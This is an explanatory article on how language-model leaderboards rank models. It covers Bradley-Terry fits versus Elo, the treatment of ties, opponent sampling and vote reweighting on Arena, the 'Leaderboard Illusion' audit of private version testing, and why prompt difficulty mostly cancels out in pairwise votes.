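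Lester Ford proved the general rule in 1957, as cited in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). A finite solution exists and is unique, up to adding the same constant to every λ, exactly when each group has at least one win over the other however the competitors are split into two groups. A connected comparison graph is necessary but not enough. The KRACH page compares the rule to the game of proving that the last-placed team is better than the champion because it beat someone who beat someone who beat the champion. If such a chain of wins or ties leads from every team to every other, all the ratings are finite. Nearly every hockey season meets this condition by the end. An exception was Fairfield's first Division I season, when it lost all 23 of its games against teams eligible for the national tournament.

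An older version of KRACH solved the problem by giving every team one tie against a fictitious opponent, like the imaginary draws in Colley's method. These ties kept affecting the ratings even after real results had made them unnecessary. The newer version instead sorts teams into groups and compares ratings only within a group.

Researchers who rank language models often add a penalty. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) maximizes the log-likelihood minus 0.01 times the sum of the squared log-strengths. The penalty pulls every rating slightly towards the average, so a competitor's actual wins exceed its expected wins by 0.02 times its log-strength. For a competitor with a log-strength of 1, about 174 Elo points above average, this difference is a fiftieth of one win, which hardly matters when the competitor has thousands of votes.

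The penalty determines an unbeaten competitor's rating. If a model has won all seven of its matches, each against an average opponent, a penalty of 0.01 puts it about 760 points above them. A penalty of 0.1 puts it about 440 points above, and the match results give no basis for choosing between the two figures.

Large arenas rarely have this problem, because even the best models lose many votes. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) analysed arena data in which GPT-4 Turbo had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses.

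### One joint fit or a running score

Elo ratings use the same win probability but estimate the strengths one match at a time. After each match, a player's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. The bracket is the difference between actual and expected wins, for a single match. At the joint fit, these differences cancel over each competitor's whole record. An Elo rating, by contrast, moves after every match and never settles.

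The last matches therefore count for more than the first. An example is the 90 matches between A and B alone, with equal starting ratings and K set to 32, a common choice. If A's 60 wins come first and B's 30 come last, B finishes more than 300 points ahead, despite having lost two thirds of the matches. If B's wins come first, A finishes about 500 points ahead. The joint fit puts A ahead by 120 points in both cases. Real votes arrive in a more mixed order, but even in random order the gap keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points at this K. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation, but a new competitor then takes longer to reach its proper rating.

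Shuffling the matches many times and averaging the ratings is a common remedy. Daynauth and colleagues did this twice on the same data, with 10,000 shuffles each time, and two models still ranked differently between the runs.

In chess, it makes sense to count recent matches more heavily because players improve and decline. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how well people and language models agree when judging answers in many languages, points out that a language model's weights are fixed, so the order of its matches should not matter. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the running Elo score does not converge to the true strengths, while the joint Bradley-Terry fit does if such strengths exist.

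Running updates also correct less well for the schedule, because they use each opponent's rating at the time of the match. If a very strong new model starts with an average rating, its first opponents lose points as though an average model had beaten them, and the Elo formula never revises those losses. In a joint fit, later votes on the new model change how much those early defeats lower the opponents' ratings.

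### What to do with ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. Arenas usually count a tie as half a win for each side, as does KRACH. The fitting condition then applies to points instead of wins. This method is simple and still ranks a full season by points, but it treats two ties the same as one win and one loss, and it gives no probability of a tie.

Fang and colleagues list two older formulas that do. Davidson's makes a tie more likely the closer the strengths are, by adding a third term to the denominator:

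P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The probability of a tie has the same denominator, with ν√(πᵢπⱼ) as the numerator, and ν is estimated from the data. Rao and Kupper assume that a judge cannot tell two similar strengths apart. In their formula, i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + θπⱼ) and j beats i with probability πⱼ/(πⱼ + θπᵢ), where θ is at least 1. The remaining probability is that of a tie. Both formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model when ties have zero probability, which happens at ν = 0 in the first and θ = 1 in the second.

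Suppose that A and B had played 90 matches with 40 wins for A, 20 for B and 30 ties. On these results alone, the three treatments give different gaps:

| Treatment of ties | Odds from fitted strengths | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 1.57 to 1 | 79 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.67 to 1 | 89 |
| Davidson | 2.00 to 1 | 120 |

Davidson's formula gives 2 to 1 because its strengths describe the odds when there is a winner. Counting ties as half-wins pulls the odds towards even. Gaps from different rows are therefore not directly comparable, and changing how a leaderboard treats ties would change its gaps even if the models stayed the same.

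In an incomplete schedule, the choice of how to treat ties could also change the order, because rating gaps add up along chains of opponents. In a full round-robin, half-wins and Davidson's formula give the same order, because both make actual points equal expected points and the proof for a full season therefore applies to both. All three treatments assume that a tie is evidence that two competitors are close in strength, but on an arena it may instead reflect an easy prompt.

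### The same code for basketball and chatbots

A Bradley-Terry fit depends little on what is being compared. LMArena designed *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that computes Arena's leaderboards, to rank any kind of competition. Its example notebooks apply the same method to votes on language models, tournaments of the video game *Super Smash Bros.*, and professional basketball seasons.

A basic fit takes about a dozen lines of code and needs three columns of data: the two competitors and the winner. In LMArena's example, which uses votes released in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash came tenth with 1061. The top ten were closely matched, since a 63-point gap on the Elo scale means users would prefer the first model to the tenth only about 59% of the time.

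The method uses the same equations for AI models as for sport. The three columns leave out the prompt and the voter, so the basic fit cannot adjust for either. The package also has an extended version that adds features of each comparison. Arena uses this version to adjust for answer style.

### Comparing the methods on language models

Daynauth and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry model with Elo, Glicko, and a Markov chain based on the random walkers of Callaghan and colleagues. Glicko is a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They used two sets of human judgments. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 matches between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 matches per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 matches between 11 models and a nearly even schedule, with 501 to 529 matches per model.

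For the first test, Daynauth and colleagues took sets of three models, A, B and C, in which A won most of its matches against B, and B won most of its matches against C. They counted how often each method ranked the three in that order. For the second test, they fitted each method to 75% of the matches and scored how closely its expected wins agreed with the actual wins in the other 25%, with 1 as a perfect score.

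| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The Bradley-Terry model kept the order most often but came third at predicting arena votes. No method could keep the order 100% of the time if the data contain cycles, because a ranking must contradict at least one result in every cycle. Daynauth and colleagues think Bradley-Terry overestimates strong models when the schedule is uneven. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, for which Bradley-Terry scored 0.82 and Elo scored 0.95. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven data sets and advise against Elo because it is unstable.

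That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fitting condition. In an unpenalized fit, GPT-4 Turbo's expected wins equal its actual wins over the matches used for fitting. If the remaining quarter of the matches was a random sample, expected and actual wins should be close in that quarter too. The fit can overestimate GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against some opponents and underestimate it against others, but it can't overestimate it overall. The difference could come from how the experiment handled ties, or from splitting the matches by date, which would favour Elo. The result is a reason to check fitted win rates for each pair of models, but it is weak evidence for preferring Elo or Glicko.

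The more reliable finding is that the methods' rankings agreed more closely on the even schedule. Correlations between them ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on SLAM and from 0.74 to 0.94 on the arena data. The Bradley-Terry ranking also correlated more strongly with raw win rates on SLAM (0.98) than on the arena data (0.91), as one would expect if it mainly corrects for the schedule.

A complete schedule makes the methods agree even more. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 ranking methods on 20 models and four mathematics benchmarks. Each benchmark had 30 questions, and every model answered every question 80 times. Each attempt counted as a match between every pair of models, and a model won if it solved the question and its rival did not. Every pair therefore met 2,400 times on each benchmark, always on the same questions.

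On average, the rankings agreed with the order by plain accuracy at 0.93 to 0.95 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical. With 20 models, about six of the 190 pairs are then in a different order. Depending on the benchmark, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the order by accuracy, and on the hardest benchmark the Bradley-Terry model was one of them. The proof for a full season guarantees that the Bradley-Terry order matches the order by accuracy if ties count as half-wins, because a model's points then rise with its accuracy. The methods that differed most, with agreement as low as 0.68, included a few voting rules and some methods that gave difficult questions more weight.

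When Hariri and colleagues used one attempt per question, even the best method on each benchmark agreed with the full ranking at only 0.78 to 0.86. Using less data changed the ranking much more than switching between most of the methods did.

### Too few matches to correct

Some rankings of language models have both an uneven schedule and very few matches. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played each other in a turn-based strategy game where each side tries to destroy the other's base. Each model played between 3 and 15 of the 54 matches. There are 105 possible pairings of 15 models, so at least 51 never took place.

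Ricci ranked the models by points per match and then by a Bradley-Terry fit to correct for the strength of their opponents. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.99. Ricci warns against reading this as confirmation, because both rankings come from the same few results and would agree in almost any case. The uncertainty intervals of the top three models all overlapped.

GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches and Grok 4.3 lost all four, so neither has a finite Bradley-Terry strength. Any finite rating for them depends on a penalty or on where the software stops. Ricci calculates that seven wins out of seven are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 59% to 100%. Ricci estimated the uncertainty of the fit by refitting the model 1,000 times, each time to 54 matches drawn at random from the record with repeats allowed. None of these samples can contain a defeat for GPT-5.5, because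 the record has none. Claude Fable 5, with two wins and one loss, would be unbeaten in about a third of the samples.

Correcting for opponents depends on knowing how strong they are, and here there is just as little evidence about them. If GPT-5.5 beat a model with two wins and three losses, that model could be anywhere from weak to very good, and the strength of its own opponents is just as uncertain. For a stable ranking, Ricci recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, with the models swapping sides of the board. For 15 models, that would take 2,100 matches.

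## How arenas choose opponents and reweight the votes

Ricci recommends at least 20 matches per pairing, which would take about 1.8 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard. Arena has five times that many, and its rules for choosing opponents determine which pairings get them.

### Who meets whom

Each time a user sends a prompt, Arena draws two models at random, but some models are more likely to be drawn than others. Some are unreleased models that their developers are testing under code names. Arena includes at least one public model in every vote and reserves at least 20% of votes for pairs of public models. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of votes and write up to 40% of all answers.

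A public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for users' experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in the version dated 30 April, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example, but the current version gives none. Sampling new models more often helps them get the votes they need before Arena can list them, and sampling leading models more often gives users better answers to read.

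Arena may retire a model if the public can no longer use it, if its series has a newer model, or if several developers offer models that are both cheaper and strictly better. The old votes stay in the calculation. In August 2025, Arena explained that votes between a retired model and a listed one still help to measure the listed one.

### Choosing the most useful pairing

Pairing models at random wastes votes on uneven matches. A model rated 400 points above another wins ten times out of eleven, and a vote between them gives only a third as much information about the gap in their ratings as a vote between equally rated models.

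In 2024, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS proposed a rule for choosing pairings as the votes come in. The chance of drawing a pairing is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes the pairing has so far and v is an estimate of how variable its results are. The difference is the amount by which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pairing's win rate. If two pairings have the same v, but one has 100 votes and the other 1,000, the site picks the first about 31 times as often. Chiang and colleagues report that the rule needs fewer votes than random pairing, sometimes far fewer. But it aims at a precise win rate for every pairing, so it keeps returning to any pairing with few votes, even a lopsided one.

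*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that collects votes inside two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one for practical assistants. Users occasionally get two or three answers from unnamed models and pick the best. By July 2025 the site had 501,003 usable comparisons of 49 models.

A new model on Inclusion Arena first plays placement matches. It meets the model in the middle of the ranking a set number of times, then the middle model of the upper or lower half, depending on the result, and so on. With 49 models, about five rounds are enough to find its approximate place. From then on it meets only models within a fixed number of points of its own rating, and the site favours neighbours that have rarely met. A Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players in much the same spirit. (Server failures also affect the schedule: when a model does not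 respond, Inclusion Arena substitutes Qwen2.5-Max, which therefore plays more matches than it otherwise would.)

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated models with ratings spread over 1,000 points. A limit of about 150 points recovered the true ratings best. They also calculated that the total variance of the ratings was 37% lower than under random pairing after 10,000 matches, and 32% lower after a million. A much tighter limit did worse because the comparison graph nearly split into disconnected parts, while a much looser one used votes on matches with predictable results.

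These gains assume that real votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which generated the simulation's results. Under that formula, multiplying the odds along a chain of neighbours gives the correct odds between the models at either end. At a limit of 150 points, a chain from the top of that ranking to the bottom needs at least seven links. If the formula is slightly wrong at each link, the site has few direct matches between distant models that could reveal the error.

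The effect of an uneven schedule also depends on the ranking method. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 models under uniform, Swiss, stratified, popularity-based, single-hub and several-hub schedules. The judges gave both votes and marks on a scale. A statistical model that combined the votes and marks and corrected for the judges' biases came closer to the true order than raw win rates and average marks in almost every setting. Under the Swiss, stratified and several-hub schedules, the raw win rates and average marks levelled off at a much lower accuracy, even with the largest samples. But the simulation did not include a plain Bradley-Terry fit, which also corrects for opponents, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that correction and how much from modelling the judges.

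### What the weights do

A plain Bradley-Terry fit gives each pairing influence in proportion to its number of votes. In the 2024 paper, LMSYS removes this dependence by dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability that the site drew that pairing. If the site draws one pairing ten times as often as another, each vote on it counts a tenth as much. This is meant to give the scores the site would have found if it had drawn every pairing equally often.

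Arena introduced the present scheme on 23 July 2025, weighting battles (its word for votes) "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear". Its reason was that new models have fewer votes than established ones, and retired models can't collect more. When LMArena released its ranking code, it likewise described the feature as fair treatment for models with fewer battles. Neither description specifies whether a battle's weight depends on how often that pair of models is compared, as in the 2024 paper, or on how often each model appears. The two methods would give different scores.

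Weighting every pair equally changes the fitting condition. In the plain fit, a model's actual wins must equal its expected wins. With equal pair weights, the sum of its win rates against each opponent must equal the sum of its predicted win rates. If every pair has met, this is the same as a full season in which each pairing counts once, so the earlier proof applies and models are ranked by their average win rate across opponents. Tang and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for pairings drawn uniformly at random, in the limit of very many matches.

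If the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, the true strengths match the win rate of every pair of models, so they remain the best fit under any weighting of the pairs. With enough votes, the fit recovers them regardless of how the site chose the pairs, so reweighting has nothing to correct.

Equal pair weights make estimates less precise because they shift influence from well-measured pairings to badly measured ones. Suppose three models are equally strong, with 1,000 votes on one pairing and 100 on each of the other two. A fit that counts every vote equally estimates the gap between the two models in the larger pairing with a standard error of about 11 Elo points. Equal pair weights raise it to about 18, and restoring the original precision would take 2.8 times as many votes. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and more ties when it introduced the scheme.

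### Three models that beat each other in a circle

The weights matter when no set of strengths fits, the situation that statisticians call misspecification. The simplest case has three models. X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time. (Whether real models form such cycles is a separate question.)

If the site draws all three pairings equally often, each model wins half its matches and the fit ties all three. If it instead collects 1,000 votes on X–Y and 100 on each of the other pairings, X wins 640 of its 1,100 matches, Y wins 460 of its 1,100, and Z wins 100 of its 200. The fit then puts X about 60 points above Y, with Z midway between them, even though no user's preferences have changed. If the site had drawn Y–Z most often instead, Y would rank first.

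The table gives the fitted scores relative to the average of the three, for several schedules and weights.

| Votes on X–Y, Y–Z, Z–X | Weights | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000, 100, 100 | None | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| 1,000, 100, 100 | Inverse to the pairing's votes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000, 100, 100 | Inverse to the product of the two models' votes | +12 | −12 | 0 |
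| 100, 100, 0 | Any | +70 | 0 | −70 |

Giving every pair equal weight restores the tie. Weighting by how often each model appears only shrinks the gap, to about 25 points in this version, because X and Y both appear often and Z does not. The size of the gap therefore depends on which frequency Arena uses.

### When the scores are unbiased

Arena states in its policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". For X, Y and Z, this is true of the weights in the 2024 paper if one accepts an even schedule as the target. LMSYS discloses this choice and calls it a default.

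Weighting every pair of models equally is a debatable default for a leaderboard of 427 models. It gives a leading model's win rate against StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B as much influence on the fit as its win rate against its closest rival, though someone deciding between two leading models would care far more about the latter. The choice of weights makes no difference if the formula relating scores to win rates is correct. Otherwise, "unbiased" means only that the scores reflect one particular average, and a different average could produce a different order.

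The claim also requires that every pairing has some chance of taking place. A retired model cannot meet one that arrives later, so there are no votes between them to reweight. In the last row of the table, Z and X never meet. The fit compares them only through their results against Y and places X about 141 points above Z, although users would prefer Z to X 60% of the time. Reweighting cannot correct this error, because the two observed pairings already count equally.

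Missing pairings can distort a ranking even when there are no cycles. Tang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consistent order. In the weaker kind, the better of any two competitors wins at least half of their matches. In the stronger kind, the better one also does at least as well against every third competitor. Under the stronger condition, a Bradley-Terry fit with uniform matchmaking recovers the true order as the number of matches grows, even if win probabilities don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The fit can get the order wrong if only the weaker condition holds, and arbitrary matchmaking can make it wrong even under the stronger one.

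It is easy to build such a case. Four models, T, U, V and W, have these true win rates:

| | Against T | Against U | Against V | Against W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | – | 51% | 61% | 91% |
| U | 49% | – | 60% | 90% |
| V | 39% | 40% | – | 55% |
| W | 9% | 10% | 45% | – |

Suppose T does slightly better than U against every opponent, but T meets only V, U meets only W, and V and W also meet each other. The fit places V 35 points above W because V wins 55% of their matches. It also places T 78 points above V and U 382 points above W, so U ends up about 270 points above T. Because V and W look almost equal in their own matches, U gets nearly as much credit for winning 90% against W as it would for winning 90% against V. The matches that would reveal the mistake, T against W and U against V, never took place. Again, reweighting the observed pairings does not change the result.

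Tang and colleagues tested the formula on 1,493,621 real arena votes on 129 models and rejected it. If the formula were correct, chance would produce a discrepancy at least as large as the one they found about one time in a thousand. In practice, the departure seems small. They also compared how well several methods predicted each next vote, using a loss that is lower for better predictions and 0.693 for coin-flipping. Elo scored 0.6607. A method that keeps a separate win rate for every pairing, and so can represent any cycle, scored 0.6619, though it had to learn each of 8,256 win rates from an average of 181 votes. On this evidence, the way an arena samples opponents is unlikely to move a middling model to the top. But leading models are often only a few points apart, so a small misfit can change their order.

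Pair weights, which are based on how often two models have met, also treat all votes within a pairing alike. If most of the votes on one pairing came from coding prompts, or from the same few users, the weights raise or lower them together and the imbalance remains. In 2026, Arena found two such imbalances in the votes it collects by turning about 10% of ordinary chats into blind comparisons. Users favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula.

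### An audit of the schedule

The most detailed criticism of Arena's schedule came from outside Arena, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models and noticed that Arena seemed to show one of them less often than its commercial rivals. The researchers accused Arena of favouring a few large companies in how often it showed models, which ones it retired, and how it handled pre-release tests.

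To test the first charge, they collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and calculated the share of each day's votes that involved each model. The highest daily share for any single model from Google or OpenAI was 34%, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta, and 3.3% for Reka, a small company. These are maximums from a sample that averages fewer than 100 votes a day, so the figures are imprecise, but that doesn't explain a tenfold difference.

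In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena did not deny the difference. It replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of developer, to improve the site for users, and that the biggest companies often have several of the best models.

The audit goes too far in treating unequal sampling as a violation of the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions. If those assumptions hold, showing a model ten times as often makes its score more precise, not higher. The schedule can move the score in either direction when they fail, as it did for X and Y. The audit appeared before Arena introduced its current weights, so the concern was more serious then than it is now.

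Frequent appearances also give a developer more data, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Adding the audit's 8.9% for fully open-source models to its 29.7% for open-weight ones gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

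To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from arena votes. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena objected that a language model had judged these answers, so the result might not hold for human votes. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the concern remains that training on arena prompts helps models do better on them.

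### Retired models and broken links

In early 2025, the site's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models. This affected about 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary models. The published criteria for retiring a model were hard to check because they depended on which models counted as the same series and on prices for models that the site often ran free of charge.

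Singh and colleagues used two simulations to show how retiring a model could change a ranking. In the first, four models took part in 2,000 votes while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, the final ranking of the four models differed from the ranking when D stayed in. Weighting every pair equally would not fix this, because all the votes between B and D would still come from the period when the first task dominated.

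In the second simulation, seven models again played 2,000 matches. The fit recovered the true order when all of them could meet, but it put the four lower-rated models in the wrong order when restrictions on who could meet left the comparison graph sparse or disconnected. Ford's theorem predicts this failure for a disconnected graph, where the software's estimate of the gap between two unconnected groups is arbitrary.

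The simulation shows a danger, but it is not evidence that Arena's graph had split. Because old votes stay in the fit, retiring a model doesn't delete any links. The graph would split only if a whole generation of models arrived after the previous one had left. The more realistic risk is that too few matches connect two parts of the graph, like the 30 matches between B and C in the league of four. If a few dozen models from one period provide the only link between 2023 and 2026, any misfit in their results shifts all the ratings on one side relative to those on the other.

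### Private versions and published scores

The audit's most damaging charge is that a developer could test several unreleased versions of a model, release the one that scored best and withdraw the others. No correction for opponents can undo this selection. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard's voting site between January and March 2025. Including the separate site for image questions, Meta's total was 43. They identified the developers by asking the models who had made them, so a few attributions may be wrong. Meta ran its tests just before it released Llama 4.

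Some of the difference between versions' scores is luck, so the highest of several scores is too high on average, even if each is an unbiased estimate. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each collects 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength. Each score then has a standard error of about 11 Elo points, and the highest is on average about 22 points above the model's true strength. If that copy collects another 1,000 votes after release and the site pools them with the old ones, the expected excess falls to about 11 points.

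Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. A developer who can withdraw the lower score benefits from this noise by keeping only the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

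The two sides gave very different figures for the benefit. The audit's simulation gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena correctly objected that the benefit depends on how much the versions differ, which the simulation assumed. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point benefit requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point benefit from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of 65 points. LMArena itself estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

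Separating luck from real differences between versions resolves much of the disagreement. LMArena's estimate covers the advantage from luck, which disappears as new votes come in. The audit's simulation also includes versions that are actually better at winning arena votes, and their advantage persists. LMArena sees nothing wrong with that, since it wants to help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair if only some developers know they can test several versions, and they object that the practice rewards whatever arena voters happen to like.

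LMArena denied that only some developers could test several versions of a model before release. It wrote that its rules on such testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

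The company's first response, on social media, had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, was disappointed because this did not address the main complaint. If a developer can enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner, the site gives it an incentive to game the rankings, and readers don't learn how its other models scored.

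### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five reforms: a ban on withdrawing scores after a test, a public limit on private versions (they suggested three at a time), equal retirement rates for proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, a return to the 2024 paper's sampling rule, and a full list of retired models.

Arena has adopted the last of these and now keeps a public list of every model retired from voting. Its policy states that developers may test multiple versions. Before an unreleased model can appear on the leaderboard, its developer must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one the public will get. Once Arena has started to test a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score.

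It has also changed how it treats scores from prerelease tests. In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark such scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if more than 10 models had been in testing at once. The rule Arena introduced in September 2025 is stricter because it applies to any model that was tested anonymously, but it is also vaguer because the "preliminary" label stays until there are "enough fresh votes". The label indicates that a score may reflect a lucky start, but it doesn't correct the score. Leaving out the early votes would remove the effect of that luck. Arena has done this at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month.

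The policy sets no fixed limit on private versions, and its sampling rules still favour near-uniform chances, with adjustments, over the 2024 formula. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena reports the results of such tests only to them. Arena publishes its ranking code but only part of its votes, and Singh and colleagues found that the published data leave out votes on private models. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the weights or recompute the leaderboard, because reweighting depends on the full number of votes in each pairing.

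## Why prompt difficulty does not behave like a schedule

Pair weights even out how often models meet, but they don't adjust for the prompts in those votes. In the simplest case, a model that drew many hard prompts needs no correction for them, unlike a team that drew the champion twice. This is true even though hard prompts and strong opponents both make it harder to do well.

### Difficulty that cancels

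Suppose the level of an answer is the model's strength minus the difficulty of the prompt, all measured in log-odds. Models A and B have strengths a and b, and the prompt has difficulty d. The log-odds that A wins the vote are

(a − d) − (b − d) = a − b

A prompt's difficulty cancels out because both models answer the same prompt. Even if A received only olympiad problems and another model received only requests for synonyms, a Bradley-Terry fit would still place both correctly, provided that a chain of matches linked them. This is an advantage of votes over marks, because a mark given to A's answer on its own reflects a − d, and someone then has to work out d. An opponent's strength doesn't cancel in this way, because only one of the two competitors has to face that opponent.

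### Difficulty that does not cancel

Exam designers describe questions in more detail, using what they call item response theory. Besides a difficulty, each question has a discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. When discrimination is high, candidates just above the question's level mostly succeed and those just below it mostly fail. When it is low, weak and strong candidates do about equally well. Applied to votes, with k as the discrimination of the prompt, the log-odds become

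k(a − d) − k(b − d) = k(a − b)

Again d cancels, but k stays. A prompt asking for the capital of France has a k close to zero, because almost every model gets it right and the vote is nearly random. As long as k is positive, its size affects how often the better model wins but not which model is better.

Prompts can also favour particular models. If f_A and f_B are the extra strength that A and B have on one kind of prompt, the log-odds are

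(a + f_A) − (b + f_B) = (a − b) + (f_A − f_B)

Adding the same bonus to both models' scores doesn't change the difference between them, just as subtracting the same penalty didn't. But if model A writes better code and model B writes better poems, A can win most votes on code and lose most on poems.

Giving every pairing the same prompts removes only part of the problem. Suppose half of all prompts have k = 0, so each model wins half the time, and on the other half A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula holds on each kind of prompt, so A beats C at 16 to 1 on the second kind. Over all prompts, A beats B 65% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those two figures the formula predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, but the true figure is 72%. On the Elo scale, A is 215 points above C when measured through B but only 165 when measured directly.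 A mixture of prompts can therefore cause misspecification even when the formula is right for every prompt.

### Two identical models, 140 points apart

Larger errors arise when the prompt mix differs between pairings. Suppose two identical models each beat a reference model 80% of the time on hard prompts and 50% on easy ones. If the first meets the reference mostly on hard prompts and the second mostly on easy ones, the first will have a higher expected win rate even though the two are equally strong.

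| | Share of hard prompts | Win rate against the reference | Elo points above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% | 182 |
| Second model | 20% | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% | 42 |

The fit puts them 140 points apart, although no user would have any reason to prefer one to the other. (Either formula can produce these numbers. The easy prompts may have k = 0, or both models may have a bonus of about 240 points over the reference on hard prompts. Votes on one pairing can't tell the two explanations apart.)

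More votes would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Weighting the pairings equally would not correct it either, because the error lies within each pairing. Direct matches between the two models reduce it. If each of the three pairings has 1,000 votes and the identical models split theirs evenly, the fitted gap shrinks to about 43 points. Removing the gap completely requires weighting the votes within each pairing by kind of prompt. When hard and easy prompts count equally, both models have a win rate of 65% against the reference, which places them 108 points above it.

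But the half-and-half split between hard and easy prompts was arbitrary. With only hard prompts, both models would be 241 points above the reference, and with only easy ones they would be level with it. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by defining a win rate as an average over a stated distribution of prompts. If one model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, and the prompts have equal weight, its win rate is 75%. An arena that accepts whatever users type also has a distribution, but nobody has chosen it. Singh and colleagues mention a released set of 33,000 arena conversations in which no question referred to Chaucer and dozens were about *Star Trek*.

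### What random pairing protects against

On Arena, large imbalances in prompt difficulty like the one in the table should be rare among models that are on the site at the same time. The site draws the two models at random, so a hard prompt is no more likely to go to one pairing than another. If half the site's prompts are hard, the share of hard prompts in a pairing with 1,000 votes would typically differ from half by 1.6 percentage points by chance. With the win rates in the example, that moves the rating gap by about 4 Elo points, which the ordinary standard error of about 12 points already includes.

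Real votes seem to support this. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) measures how much more lopsided matches between related models are than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with 1 meaning no difference. Reweighting each pair's votes to a common prompt mix, using 24 combinations of difficulty, code, language and conversation turn, gave values of 1.37, 1.25 and 1.13 for three kinds of relationship. Giving every model a separate score each week, so that each pair was compared only with opponents from the same week, gave 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. This close agreement suggests that prompts and timing distort these comparisons very little, and the paper concludes that related and unrelated pairs "already see similar prompts".

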